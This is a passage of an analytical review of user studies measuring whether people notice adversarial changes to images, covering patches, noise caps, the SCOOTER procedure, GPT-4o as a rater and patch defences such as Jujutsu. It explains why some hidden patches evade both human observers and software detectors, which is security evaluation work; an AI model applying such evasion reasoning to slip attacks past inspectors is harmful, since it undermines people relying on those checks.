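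An attack concentrated on fewer pixels has to change each one more. In one example, the attack needed 14 steps when the average of E was 0.43 and 86 steps when it was 0.04. The method therefore helps only if the texture hides the extra change. The texture doesn't always hide it, and the researchers point to remaining traces around strong edges.

In a test of the method, 35 people saw 240 pairs of images for five seconds each and clicked "Identical" or "Different". A third of the pairs showed the same image twice, a third paired an original with a version altered by the standard attack, and a third paired an original with a version whose changes were hidden in texture. Participants almost always recognised the identical pairs. On average, they called fewer than half of the standard attack's pairs identical, but more than half of the hidden attack's. The difference between the attacks was very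 large, at about 2.3 standard deviations.

When Göpfert and colleagues showed participants an original image paired with a version containing hidden changes, participants called the two identical significantly less often than they did for pairs that really were identical. This contradicts the researchers' conclusion that people do not perceive the changed images as different from the originals. The evidence does support their milder statement that the changes are "barely perceptible", at least compared with the standard attack.

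### Masking and saliency

In the previous section's formula, saliency affects g, the probability that people look at a change. Masking lowers a and b, the probabilities that they notice the change with and without looking at it.

Saliency and masking can favour opposite places for an attack. A clear sky may have low saliency, but it offers almost no masking, so faint noise shows as soon as someone glances at it. A patterned dress may attract attention and still hide the noise well. Göpfert and colleagues chose detailed regions over places "where an observer might not care to look", and noted that edges and other regions of interest tend to have high entropy. An attacker who picked the darkest parts of a contrast map would often avoid the texture that hides noise best. Texture hides noise better than it hides a break in the pattern, such as the blank square on a chequered surface in the earlier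 worked example.

Göpfert and colleagues also suggest that their attack works because it disturbs people's eye movements less than ordinary attacks do. They write that the user study confirms this, but the study recorded only which button people clicked. It shows that the changes were harder to see, but not whether eye movements had anything to do with it.

### What people detect at 4/255 and 8/255

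In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested the usual L∞ caps on 330 people recruited online. Each person judged 50 photographs of birds: ten originals and four altered versions of each, with caps of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Before starting, participants saw an example of the strongest change and one of the weakest, each with an unaltered image.

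| Largest change per value | How often people called the image altered |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | Almost never |
| 4/255 | More than half the time |
| 8/255 | More than 80% of the time |

Redgrave and Czajka include unaltered images in their chart of these rates but do not discuss false alarms in the text. The false-alarm rate was probably low, because participants almost always judged images altered by only 1/255 to be unaltered. If they had often called unaltered images altered, they would have done the same with these. If the false-alarm rate was at most 20%, the result at 8/255 corresponds to a d′ of at least about 1.7, twice the value for the 2021 inconspicuous patch.

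Capping a change at 8/255, or even 4/255, does not make it invisible to someone who is looking for it. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful. Their further claim that even untrained operators could identify the cause of most errors at this strength goes too far, because their participants had just seen examples of the noise and knew it was coming. Participants also saw every bird five times, so they could compare versions from memory.

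Zhao and colleagues got a much lower figure. At 8/255, their participants caught 27.4% of the altered images, although they too were looking for changes. Half of their images were altered, and the noise came from a different attack. The bird photographs may also have had more plain sky and water, where noise is easier to see.

Attacks with the same cap can differ greatly in how visible their changes are. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, ten people saw 40 images from four attacks, all with a cap of 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from each of the two least visible. Because people had to pick half the images, these percentages only rank the attacks by visibility.

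Whether people notice a change also depends on the viewing conditions and the standard of judgement. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election-security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and decided by majority vote that noise of 16/255 was imperceptible. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, volunteers comparing faces side by side identified the one altered at the same strength 88.3% of the time.

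A cap also limits only the largest change, and the noise may stay well below it. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), raising the cap from 10 to 50 only doubled the average magnitude of the noise, from 4.5 to 9.1. A majority of the 11 viewers correctly judged whether a face had been altered for 47% of the images at the lower cap and 82% at the higher one.

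Some recent papers no longer treat the cap as evidence of what people can see. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not call even its 8/255 changes imperceptible. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its 8/255 noise with harmless edits and finds that, measured by LPIPS, the noise alters an image about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper still makes "no claim of invisibility", because the noise is visible in a minority of its images on close inspection.

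An attacker may not need changes as large as 8/255. On the bird photographs, Redgrave and Czajka cut one ordinary classifier's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15% with changes of at most 1/255, the size that people almost always missed. Classifiers trained to resist attacks were fooled less often. The best one with the same design still classified 44% of the birds correctly at 1/255 but only 5.6% at 8/255, so an attacker who wants to fool these classifiers reliably has to make changes that people are more likely to see.

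## How the question put to people changes the answer

The same attack can get different results when the question changes. In the two tests by Zhao and colleagues, people flagged 42% of one attack's images when they labelled images one at a time, but about 30% when they had to pick the 20 most altered out of 40. The change in question alone could explain the gap, because images from a more visible attack took up many of the 20 picks.

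Most studies put only one question to people, so their readers have to work out how much it influenced the result.

### Comparing an image with its original

In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) report a very low detection rate for what they call an invisible patch. Their patch covers 14% of the image, almost eight times the share of the 2021 inconspicuous patch. They look for a place where the victim model is sensitive and the texture is busy enough to hide changes, then lighten or darken the existing pixels while keeping their basic colour.

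Twenty-eight people viewed 20 pairs of images, each an original and an altered version. Ten pairs had the invisible patch, and ten had a rival patch made of ordinary adversarial noise capped at 16/255. Participants could answer that the left image was adversarial, that the right one was, that both looked clean, or that both looked adversarial. They picked the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs with the invisible patch and 94.5% of those with the rival.

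The 4.2% can't be compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, because that figure applies only when people must choose one of the two images. In this study, people who saw no difference could answer "both look clean", which did not count as a correct pick. Someone who always gave that answer would score 0%.

If participants saw the patch in 4.2% of pairs and had no idea in the rest, they would have scored 4.2% + 95.8%/2 = 52.1% in a forced choice, because they would have guessed half of the rest correctly. But people who answer "both look clean" may still have a faint suspicion. Observers with a d′ of 1 would score 76% in a forced choice, but if they are so cautious that they call a clean image adversarial only 0.3% of the time, they will pick the altered image in only about 4% of pairs. The 4.2% could therefore correspond to a forced-choice score close to 50% or well above it. The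 number of wrong picks helps distinguish these cases, because participants who chose the clean image about as often as the altered one were probably guessing.

The rival patch's 94.5% shows that participants were willing to call an image adversarial when they noticed something. The comparison is good evidence that the new patch is much harder to see than the rival, even with the original image alongside. But as in the 2021 survey, the obvious rival patch may have led participants to overlook subtler changes.

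All 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and 82% knew about adversarial examples. That should make them good at recognising ordinary adversarial noise, but it may not help much with a patch that only lightens and darkens existing texture, which a photo retoucher might be better at spotting. Dutta and Zhang did not test people without a machine-learning background, so the study does not show how much expertise mattered.

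### Judging one image at a time

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020) asked people whether images looked realistic. Their attack, AdvCam, gives the adversarial change a chosen style, such as stains on a stop sign. They showed images one at a time to 130 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who chose between "natural and realistic" and "not natural or realistic". The participants made 1,953 choices in total.

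| Attack | Judged "natural and realistic" |
|---|---|
| AdvCam | 80.7% |
| Faint noise, up to 16/255 | 77.3% |
| Plain adversarial patch | 19.0% |

Duan and colleagues describe three types of image in their survey, all adversarial, and mention no unaltered photographs, so the 80.7% is hard to interpret. If people had called 82% of ordinary photographs natural, AdvCam's images would have passed almost as often as ordinary ones. But if that figure were 98%, people would have rejected AdvCam's images nearly ten times as often as ordinary photographs. The driving study by Li and colleagues did include clean cars, and AdvCam's cars scored more than a point below them on a five-point scale, though their design was a cartoon Pikachu.

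The survey also doesn't show that AdvCam looks more natural than faint noise. The researchers report a margin of 1.53 points for each figure, which matches one standard error for this number of choices, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +8 points. That interval fits their more modest claim that the two are equally stealthy. But faint noise at 16/255 is a low standard, because people who look for it often see it. People may also see grain in a photograph and still call it realistic.

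In the user study in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people saw single images and answered "Is this image original or modified?" They called 91.5% of the unaltered images original, but only 57.0% of the images from the least visible attack. If they had been unable to tell the two kinds apart, they would have called both original at the same rate. Comparing the 57.0% only with the paper's stated chance level of 50% would therefore make the attack seem less noticeable than it was. The rates correspond to a d′ of z(0.430) − z(0.085) = 1.20, compared with 0.83 for the 2021 inconspicuous patch. The paper treats the result as a rough indication because there were so few participants.

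### Rating images on a scale

A rating scale can record degrees of doubt that a yes-or-no question can't, but the ratings still need something to compare them with. In *Patch of Invisibility*, Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023) asked 40 people to rate nine patches from 1 (least natural) to 7 (most natural). The patches are meant to hide people from programs that detect people in images. Three came from the researchers' own method and three from each of two earlier methods. When the ratings were converted to a scale from 0% to 100%, the researchers' own patches averaged 72.3%, and those from the earlier methods averaged 59.6% and 14.6%.

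One patch scored exactly 0% and another exactly 100%. If the ratings were converted directly to percentages, all 40 people would have had to give the first patch a 1 and the second a 7, which is unlikely. The researchers probably rescaled the ratings so that the lowest-rated patch got 0% and the highest-rated got 100%. If so, 72.3% is a position between the lowest-rated and highest-rated patches, and all nine could still have looked artificial. The paper mentions a comparison with authentic images, but its results list only the patches.

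The new patches' lead over the better of the earlier methods is also uncertain. The new patches scored 58%, 74% and 85%, and the earlier method's scored 25%, 54% and 100%. These scores vary so much that a different choice of three patches could easily have reversed the order. Participants also rated how authentic each patch looked, which does not show whether a guard would find it odd on someone's shirt.

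*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a test in which each participant rated 25 original and 75 altered images on the same 27-inch monitor in one room. Each image appeared for two seconds, and the participant then had ten seconds to rate its artifacts from 1 to 5. Using one monitor removes a source of variation that online studies can't control, and two seconds is closer to a passing glance than unlimited viewing. However, "artifacts" can include blur or poor compression, so a low-quality original could get a bad rating without anyone suspecting an attack.

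### The SCOOTER procedure

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER as a standard procedure for testing whether people notice unrestricted adversarial examples. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online service for research studies, and used its filters to exclude anyone who reported colour blindness or was not fluent in English.

The remaining people took two tests. In the first, they identified digits in five coloured dot patterns, and a single mistake disqualified them. In the second, they read an explanation of common edits and then had to find the edited photograph in at least five of six pairs. Someone guessing would pass the second test about 11% of the time. The researchers had edited these photographs by hand so that participants wouldn't learn the style of a particular attack.

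Those who passed rated 106 images, one at a time, on this scale:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| −2 | Definitely modified |
| −1 | Probably modified |
| 0 | Unsure |
| +1 | Probably real |
| +2 | Definitely real |

Fifty of the images were unaltered, and 50 came from one attack. The other six were attention checks. Three were badly distorted photographs that any attentive person would call modified, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six. They drew each person's images at random, so someone who saw an altered image did not necessarily see the original.

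The researchers used ratings from 346 people and excluded about 250 others who failed one of the tests or the attention checks. More than 100 failed the colour test, though they had all told Prolific that they were not colour-blind. Many of them never used the option "I don't see a digit", which suggests that at least some were careless. Screening matters because careless answers usually make an attack seem better hidden than it is. Someone who clicks at random will give altered and unaltered images about the same average rating.

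The study covered six attacks, with a separate group of participants for each. Three recolour photographs: SemAdv, by Hosseini and Poovendran; cAdv, from *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*; and NCF, from *Natural Color Fool*. The other three, DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA, use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

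An attacker wants people to see no difference between altered and unaltered images, and researchers often claim that people see none because a study failed to show that they do. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) does this for a different kind of attack, in which someone alters training images so that a model learns a hidden weakness. Twenty people saw groups of five images and tried to find the altered one in each group. They failed nearly 80% of the time. The paper concludes that the changes are "effectively imperceptible" because this result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

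But a test can also find no difference because it is too small. With only four or five participants, even a fairly visible change might not produce a statistically significant result. The backdoor study was not tiny, since it used 200 groups of images from each of three collections, but concluding that there is no difference still requires an argument about how large a difference the study could have missed.

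An equivalence test provides this argument. Before looking at the result, researchers choose a margin within which a difference is too small to matter. They then have to show that the true difference lies within it. Fazlija and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 rating points. Let Δ be the average rating of unaltered images minus the average rating of altered ones. The two one-sided tests (TOST) try to rule out a Δ below −0.2 and a Δ above +0.2:

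t₁ = (Δ̂ + 0.2) / SE and t₂ = (Δ̂ − 0.2) / SE.

Here Δ̂ is the measured gap and SE is its standard error. In a large study with a 5% significance level, the attack passes only if t₁ is above 1.645 and t₂ is below −1.645. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must fit between −0.2 and +0.2.

The invented results below show how this differs from an ordinary test for a difference.

| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
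|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.28 to 0.38 | No difference found | Fails |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No difference found | Passes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Difference found | Passes |

In the first row, a researcher could truthfully report no significant difference even though the true gap might be almost twice the margin. In the last row, people rate the two kinds of image differently, but by less than the researchers decided would matter.

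Each SCOOTER participant rated 100 images, not counting the attention checks, so the ratings were not independent. SCOOTER used a linear mixed-effects model to estimate the gap and its error. The model accounts for some people being more suspicious than others and some photographs looking odd even when unaltered.

### How the six attacks did

| Attack | Unaltered images | Altered images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
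| AdvPP | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |

AdvPP came closest to passing, with a gap of 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106. It passed the first of the two tests, which required the gap to be significantly above −0.2 (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻²³). It failed the second, which required the gap to be significantly below 0.2 (p = 1.000). The other five attacks had larger gaps and also failed the second test.

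Fazlija and colleagues treat these failures as evidence that people rated the altered images lower by more than the margin. A failed equivalence test alone does not prove that, since a small study can fail one even if the images look identical. The conclusion is still correct here, because a p-value of 1.000 in a one-sided test means that the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would be highly significant.

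The choice of margin can be criticized for a different reason. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 50 participants from their first three experiments and found that a group's average rating of unaltered images varied by up to about 0.2. A margin based on this variation reflects how much the measurements fluctuate rather than how large a difference an inspector would act on, and it would shrink if the groups were larger. All six attacks would still have failed with a margin of 1.

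The researchers conclude that people can "easily distinguish" altered images from authentic ones. That is fair for NCF and cAdv but too strong for AdvPP, whose altered images had an average rating about halfway between "unsure" and "probably modified". AdvPP and ACA also lowered people's trust in the unaltered photographs, whose ratings averaged 0.59 and 0.72 in those experiments and between 0.92 and 1.03 in the others. Participants in those two experiments took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 for the other attacks. So people's rating of an image depends on the other images in the study, even when they see one at a time.

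The researchers expected more sophisticated attacks to be more convincing. AdvPP fit this expectation, but SemAdv, the oldest and simplest of the six attacks, had a smaller gap than three of the more elaborate ones.

### Programs in place of people

A SCOOTER study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues also looked for cheaper substitutes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o guidelines based on the participants' instructions and had it rate each image separately on the same scale. Rating all the altered images from one attack would cost at most about $5.

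GPT-4o gave 95.8% of the unaltered photographs a positive rating, with an average of 1.81. The table shows how often it rated altered images as modified and the gap between its average ratings for unaltered and altered images.

| Attack | Rated as modified by GPT-4o | Gap, GPT-4o | Gap, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 89.1% | 2.71 | 1.98 |
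| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 94.7% | 3.31 | 2.72 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o reliably detects only four of the six attacks. That is right if detection is measured by the share of images the model rated as modified, and anyone using it to decide whether a particular AdvPP image would pass as unmodified would usually get the wrong answer. But the model rated nearly everything as more real than people did, including unaltered photographs. It rated AdvPP's images lower than those photographs, and the gap was slightly larger than in people's ratings. Ranking the six attacks by this gap gives almost the same order for the model as for people, with only DiffAttack out of place.

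GPT-4o could therefore be useful for a first ranking of attacks, if researchers also have it rate unaltered images. Six averages are too few to support a stronger claim, and they do not show whether the model and people flag the same images. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might be stricter or more lenient.

Standard image scores did much worse. Fazlija and colleagues calculated seven scores that developers use to judge image generators. These scores use features from a neural network to compare a collection of altered images with a collection of real ones. Some measure how far apart the collections are, and others measure how well one covers the variety in the other. In the combined ranking, NCF came first with 29 points and cAdv second with 18, although people found these two the most obvious. AdvPP came fifth with 14.

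The researchers take this as a sign that the scores don't match human perception. Part of the reason may be the size of the collections, which contained only images that had fooled the victim model, about 2,700 for NCF and 240 for AdvPP. Even if every image in it is flawless, a small collection can't cover nearly all the scenes in the original photographs, as a large collection of recoloured versions can. On the Fréchet distance, a common measure of the difference between two collections, the two smallest collections did worst and the largest did best. On another distance measure, AdvPP came second and NCF third. Comparing equally large collections made from the same photographs would show how much of the poor ranking is due to size.

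### The hardened victim model

All six attacks had to fool a classifier trained to resist small changes, on photographs it recognised with high confidence. Smaller changes might have fooled an ordinary classifier, and people might have missed more of them. Fazlija and colleagues note that their altered images look more heavily edited than the samples in the original NCF and cAdv papers. They suggest that the classifier's training may be responsible, or that the original researchers may have picked their best-looking samples.

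The study used the attack settings from the original papers, which limits how much the hardened model could have increased the changes. Some attacks would still have run longer on each image. SemAdv, for example, keeps trying new colours until the classifier makes a mistake. The results therefore apply best to attacks on hardened models, and they do not refute a claim that one of these attacks goes unnoticed against an ordinary model. Running the same attacks on both kinds of model, and showing people both sets of images, would settle how much the choice of model mattered.

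### Observers who expect changes

SCOOTER's participants knew they were looking for modified images. Fazlija and colleagues say their task descriptions avoid giving participants expectations, but the study's public title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?" The instructions showed examples of edits and warned that some would be hard to notice. Participants could also rank higher on a leaderboard by rating more images correctly. Like participants in the 2021 survey, they probably noticed more than unsuspecting viewers would.

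Including unaltered images solves part of this problem. If the instructions made people more suspicious of everything, ratings would fall for both altered and unaltered images, and the gap between them might hardly change. But the instructions probably also made people look more closely, which would widen the gap.

The instructions also told participants to count photo filters, greyscale and unusually sharp edges as modifications. Someone who thought a holiday photograph had a filter on it was therefore supposed to rate it as modified, even if it looked completely ordinary to them. This makes the study a good test of whether people notice alterations, but a weaker test of whether the images look natural. Fazlija and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the attacks do not produce "benign-looking" images.

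Screening seems to have had little effect on the results. The test with six pairs excluded people who were poor at spotting edits, which could have left an unusually observant group. But when the researchers in the cAdv experiment included seven people who had found only four of the six edited photographs, the gap between unaltered and altered images fell only from 2.59 to 2.54. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 29, and used their own screens, so an older inspector with a poor monitor might miss more.

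### What an unprompted study would add

An unprompted study would give people some other task, such as sorting photographs by place, and include an altered image among the photographs. Afterwards, the researchers would ask whether anything had seemed unusual, and only then whether any image had been altered. This is closer to the situation of an inspector who has no reason to suspect an attack. A second group would do the same task with the original version of that image, because some people will report something odd in any set of photographs.

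A study of whether people notice a change they weren't told to expect needs many participants, since each person can only be surprised once. If about 10% of people notice the change, researchers need roughly 385 participants to measure that rate to within three percentage points. SCOOTER needed only 50 per attack because each person rated 100 images.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a study of whether altered traffic signs looked inconspicuous to people. The researchers asked participants, "Do you think this image is likely to appear in daily life?" They avoided asking whether an image seemed adversarial or malicious, because that could have made participants suspicious. They also checked which sign people thought they saw, since an image that people misread in the same way as the model is not really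 an adversarial example. For one rival attack that included the word "STOP", 68% of participants identified the image as a stop sign.

Asking people whether they would see a sign in daily life hides the purpose of the study better than asking them to find modifications. But it still makes them examine the sign, while a driver might pass it without looking closely. People who answer "yes" may also have noticed the alteration, and people who answer "no" may do so only because the sign is from another country.

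## Noticeability, attack success and detection by software

An unnoticed attack is useless if it doesn't fool the model. Fooling the model and avoiding notice can conflict, because a larger change usually affects the model's output more and is also easier for people to see. The size of the conflict depends on whether we compare settings of one method or different methods.

### Adjusting a single method

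Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, looked for a way to balance the two aims. Their adversarial patches worked much less often once they were narrower than about 30% of the image. A patch wider than that is hard to overlook, so they made large patches partly transparent. Each pixel of the altered image is a mixture,

x′ = M·p + (1 − M)·x,

where p is the patch, x is the original image and M is the opacity at that pixel, from 0 to 1. They call the average of M over the patch its obtrusiveness. The training rewards the wrong answer that the attacker wants and penalises the square of the obtrusiveness.

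They compared each semi-transparent patch with a smaller, opaque one of equal obtrusiveness. Their formula gives every opaque patch a score of 1, whatever its size, so they presumably matched total opacity instead. A patch 100 pixels wide with an average opacity of 0.25 would then match an opaque patch 50 pixels wide. The semi-transparent patches generally fooled the classifier more often than the opaque ones.

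This doesn't show that people would find them harder to see. Fendley and colleagues treat obtrusiveness as a measure of how much of the scene a patch hides. They acknowledge that they have not tied this measure to human perception and would need to do so before claiming that people would not notice a patch. The 2021 survey shows that patches with the same opacity can differ greatly in how often people notice them. The toaster patch and the 2021 inconspicuous patch both replace the original pixels completely, so both have an opacity of 1, yet people marked 94% of the images with the first and 37% of those with the second.

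A larger patch is not always easier to see, either. When Dutta and Zhang enlarged their 2025 invisible patch from 2% of the image to 14%, its success rate rose from 72.2% to 99.4%. The altered area also became more similar to the original, apparently because the attack could spread its changes more thinly. By contrast, more rounds of optimisation raised the success rate but slightly reduced the similarity. Giving more weight to hiding the change raised the similarity but reduced the success rate, until the weight became so large that both fell. These comparisons used computed similarity scores, which were poor guides to what people saw in earlier experiments.

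Moving a patch away from the main object doesn't have to weaken it much. Fendley and colleagues used an explanation map to find the regions that mattered most and least to the classifier. For target labels of medium difficulty, patches trained at random positions succeeded 90% of the time when placed in the most important regions and 77% in the least important. Patches trained for the least important regions succeeded there 89% of the time. People may still look at the regions that matter least to the classifier.

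### Comparing six attacks

The SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues lets readers compare attack success with human judgement across methods. It ran all six attacks against the same hardened classifier on the same 2,966 photographs. People then rated how real the altered images looked, from −2 to +2.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Average rating of altered images |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 |
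| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 |

The least successful attack looked the most real, and the most successful looked the least real. A rank correlation summarises how well the two orders agree. If d is the difference between an attack's two ranks and n is the number of attacks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − (6 × 64) / (6 × 35) = −0.83.

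This negative correlation is strong, but it is based on only six attacks. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would occur about 5.8% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 5% significance level.

The result also depends on how one measures noticeability. The gap between the average ratings of unaltered and altered images has a correlation of 0.71 with the success rate, so stronger attacks were again easier to see. But if the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation this strong would still occur about 14% of the time. Without the two extremes, AdvPP and NCF, the correlation across the other four attacks is exactly zero.

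Fazlija and colleagues write that success against the model "does not correlate" with imperceptibility. This is too strong if it means the two are unrelated, because their data tend towards a negative relationship and are too few to rule one out. Their conclusion that a high success rate does not go together with high imperceptibility is better worded.

People rated only the images that had fooled the classifier, which may have exaggerated the relationship. AdvPP's few successes may have been on easy photographs that needed little change, whereas NCF's successes included most of the difficult ones. It would be fairer to compare the attacks using only photographs on which all six succeeded.

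A well-hidden attack can still be strong, even if the negative correlation across these attacks is real. In *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (Bai, Luo and Zhao, 2021), the new patch fooled Inception V3 more often than PS-GAN or Google Patch did, and people noticed it far less often. The 2025 invisible patch also did better on both measures than the noise patch it was compared with. On one classifier, it succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the noise patch. One method can therefore do better than another on both measures even if there is a trade-off between them within each method.

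### Fooling the model and passing the observer

An attacker who faces an inspector needs both outcomes on the same image. If F means that the image fools the model and U means that the observer does not flag it, the probability of both is

P(F and U) = P(F) × P(U given F).

The second factor covers only images that fooled the model, and the 2021 study doesn't report it. The best available estimate is the share of all patched images that people left unmarked. This requires assuming that fooling the model and going unmarked are independent. The last column shows the range possible without this assumption.

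| Patch | Fooled Inception V3 | Not marked by people | Both, if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconspicuous patch (2021) | 99.6% | 63.0% | 63% | 62.6% to 63.0% |
| PS-GAN | 88.0% | 10.1% | 9% | 0% to 10.1% |
| Google Patch | 56.9% | 6.4% | 4% | 0% to 6.4% |

The new patch comes first by a wide margin however the outcomes are related. It almost always fooled the model, so it must have done so on nearly every image where people missed it, which makes its range narrow. These figures assume that the images in the survey were typical of those in the attack test. People also marked 12% of the untouched photographs, so even a perfectly hidden patch with the same success rate would have scored only about 87%.

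The assumption of independence matters more when an attack often fails. Against a version of Inception V3 trained to resist attacks, the 2021 patch succeeded 60.2% of the time. Multiplying by 63.0% gives a combined figure of 38% if the two rates are independent, but without that assumption the true value could be anywhere from 23% to 60%.

Successful attacks could be either harder or easier to notice than failed ones. An attack that keeps strengthening a change until the model makes an error will leave the most visible changes on the most resistant images. If it also stops after a fixed number of steps, its failures may be the most visible images of all, and observers would then miss its successful changes more often than they miss its changes overall. A cluttered photograph might also make the attack more likely to succeed and the patch harder to notice. But if the attack works only when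 the patch has strong colours, its successes will be easier to notice than its failures.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing the model and the observers on the same images and counting how often both are fooled. They should include images that failed to fool the model, because an observer may still notice these and expose the attacker for no gain.

In the data from Fazlija and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every altered image that had fooled the classifier. With GPT-4o in place of a human observer, we can therefore calculate exactly how often each attack both fooled the classifier and went unnoticed. NCF fooled the classifier on 92.2% of the photographs, but GPT-4o missed only 5.3% of those images, so the combined figure is 4.9%. AdvPP was much harder for GPT-4o to detect but rarely fooled the classifier, and its combined figure is 5.7%. ACA had the highest combined figure,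 16.5%, although it ranked first on neither measure. Human observers might have produced a different ranking.

A combined figure also applies only to the conditions in which researchers measured its parts. Bai and colleagues photographed five street signs from 15 positions each, with and without a printed patch. Inception V3 misclassified 8 of the 75 photographs without a patch and 41 of the 75 with one. Nobody surveyed people about the printed patches, so the combined figure for these patches is unknown.

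### Detection by people and by software

Bai and colleagues tested whether people detected their patch, but not whether software did.

Dutta and Zhang tested several kinds of patch against six defences, most of which try to locate a patch and then remove or repair it. The defences included Jujutsu (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) and Jedi, which looks for regions with unusually high entropy and fills them in. The patches were designed to make a classifier output "toaster", and an attack counted as successful if the classifier still did so after the defence had processed the image. Together with the surveys, these tests provide an example of each combination.

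| | Software stops the attack | Software does not stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| People usually notice | Google Patch: people marked 94% in the 2021 survey, and none succeeded against Jujutsu | Noise patch: people picked it out in 94.5% of pairs, and 95.1% succeeded against Jujutsu |
| People rarely notice | 2025 invisible patch: people picked it out in 4.2% of pairs, and Jedi stopped about a fifth | 2025 invisible patch: 99.8% succeeded against Jujutsu |

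The bottom-left example is the weakest because Jedi let most of the invisible patches through. The test also scores the classifier's final output, so a defence may have located a patch but failed to repair the image, or disrupted an attack without locating the patch.

The noise patch is the most useful example for judging claims about hidden attacks, because people found it almost every time but Jujutsu hardly ever stopped it. An attack's success against a software defence is therefore not evidence that people will miss the change.

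### How Jujutsu locates a patch

Jujutsu relies on a property of patches like the toaster sticker, which are designed to produce the same wrong answer in any picture. It checks for this in four steps:

1. Compute an explanation map from the gradients of the classifier's output, averaged over several noisy copies of the image.
2. Smooth the map, so that a dense cluster of influential pixels counts for more than a single bright pixel, and draw a box around the highest point. The box covers about 20% of the image.
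3. Copy the contents of the box into two other images, in the place that matters least to the classifier.
4. If the classifier gives both of these images the same label as the original, report a patch.

Chen and colleagues tested Jujutsu on four image collections, with patches covering 5%, 6% or 7% of the image. On average, it detected 95.93% of the adversarial images and raised false alarms on 3.33% of the clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 69%, for the smallest patches on a collection of celebrity faces. On another collection, the false alarm rate reached 9%.

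An earlier defence called SentiNet also uses explanation maps. In tests by Chen and colleagues on ImageNet photographs, SentiNet detected 73% of the attacks with 7.7% false alarms. Jujutsu, using a further check described below, detected 97% with 1.7% false alarms. SentiNet's developers might have chosen better settings for it than Chen and colleagues did.

Many false alarms come from things that people can easily see. If a photograph shows a small bird, the box may contain the whole bird. The classifier then recognises the bird in the other images too, and Jujutsu wrongly flags it as a patch. To reduce such errors, Jujutsu uses another network to repaint the suspicious area, then runs the classifier again. If the label stays the same, Jujutsu withdraws the alarm. Repainting the whole area reduced false alarms to 0.71% on average, while detection stayed at about 96%.

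This improvement matters when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 images contain a patch. The first version would catch about 96 of them and raise about 3,300 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. The repainting check would cut the false alarms to about 700, and 12% of all alarms would then be real. A person would still have to look through hundreds of harmless images, and might dismiss a well-hidden patch as another false alarm.

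An explanation map measures influence on the classifier's output, so it can highlight a change that no person sees. If shifting a small region by one brightness level changes the classifier's answer, the map may highlight that region even though the shift is too faint for human eyes. A large sticker that has no effect on the classifier may hardly appear on the map, although people can easily see it.

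Chen and colleagues also tested patches designed to have little influence on the explanation map, and the average success rate fell from 99% on unprotected models to 4.9%. A patch needs a strong influence to control the answer in any picture, and the map shows that influence.

The attack fits the 2025 invisible patch to one photograph, so the patch doesn't have to work in others. Copied into another image, it would probably not make the classifier output "toaster", so Jujutsu would treat it as harmless. This could also explain why Jujutsu missed the noise patch. If so, the invisible patch's 99.8% success rate has little to do with how faint it is.

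### What the Grad-CAM maps of the invisible patch show

Dutta and Zhang offer another explanation for their patch's success against defences. They computed Grad-CAM maps and checked whether the highest point lay inside the patch. It lay outside in about 70% of the adversarial images, on average over four classifiers. They infer that the patch usually doesn't draw the classifier's "attention", and that defences that look for a highly influential region can therefore miss it.

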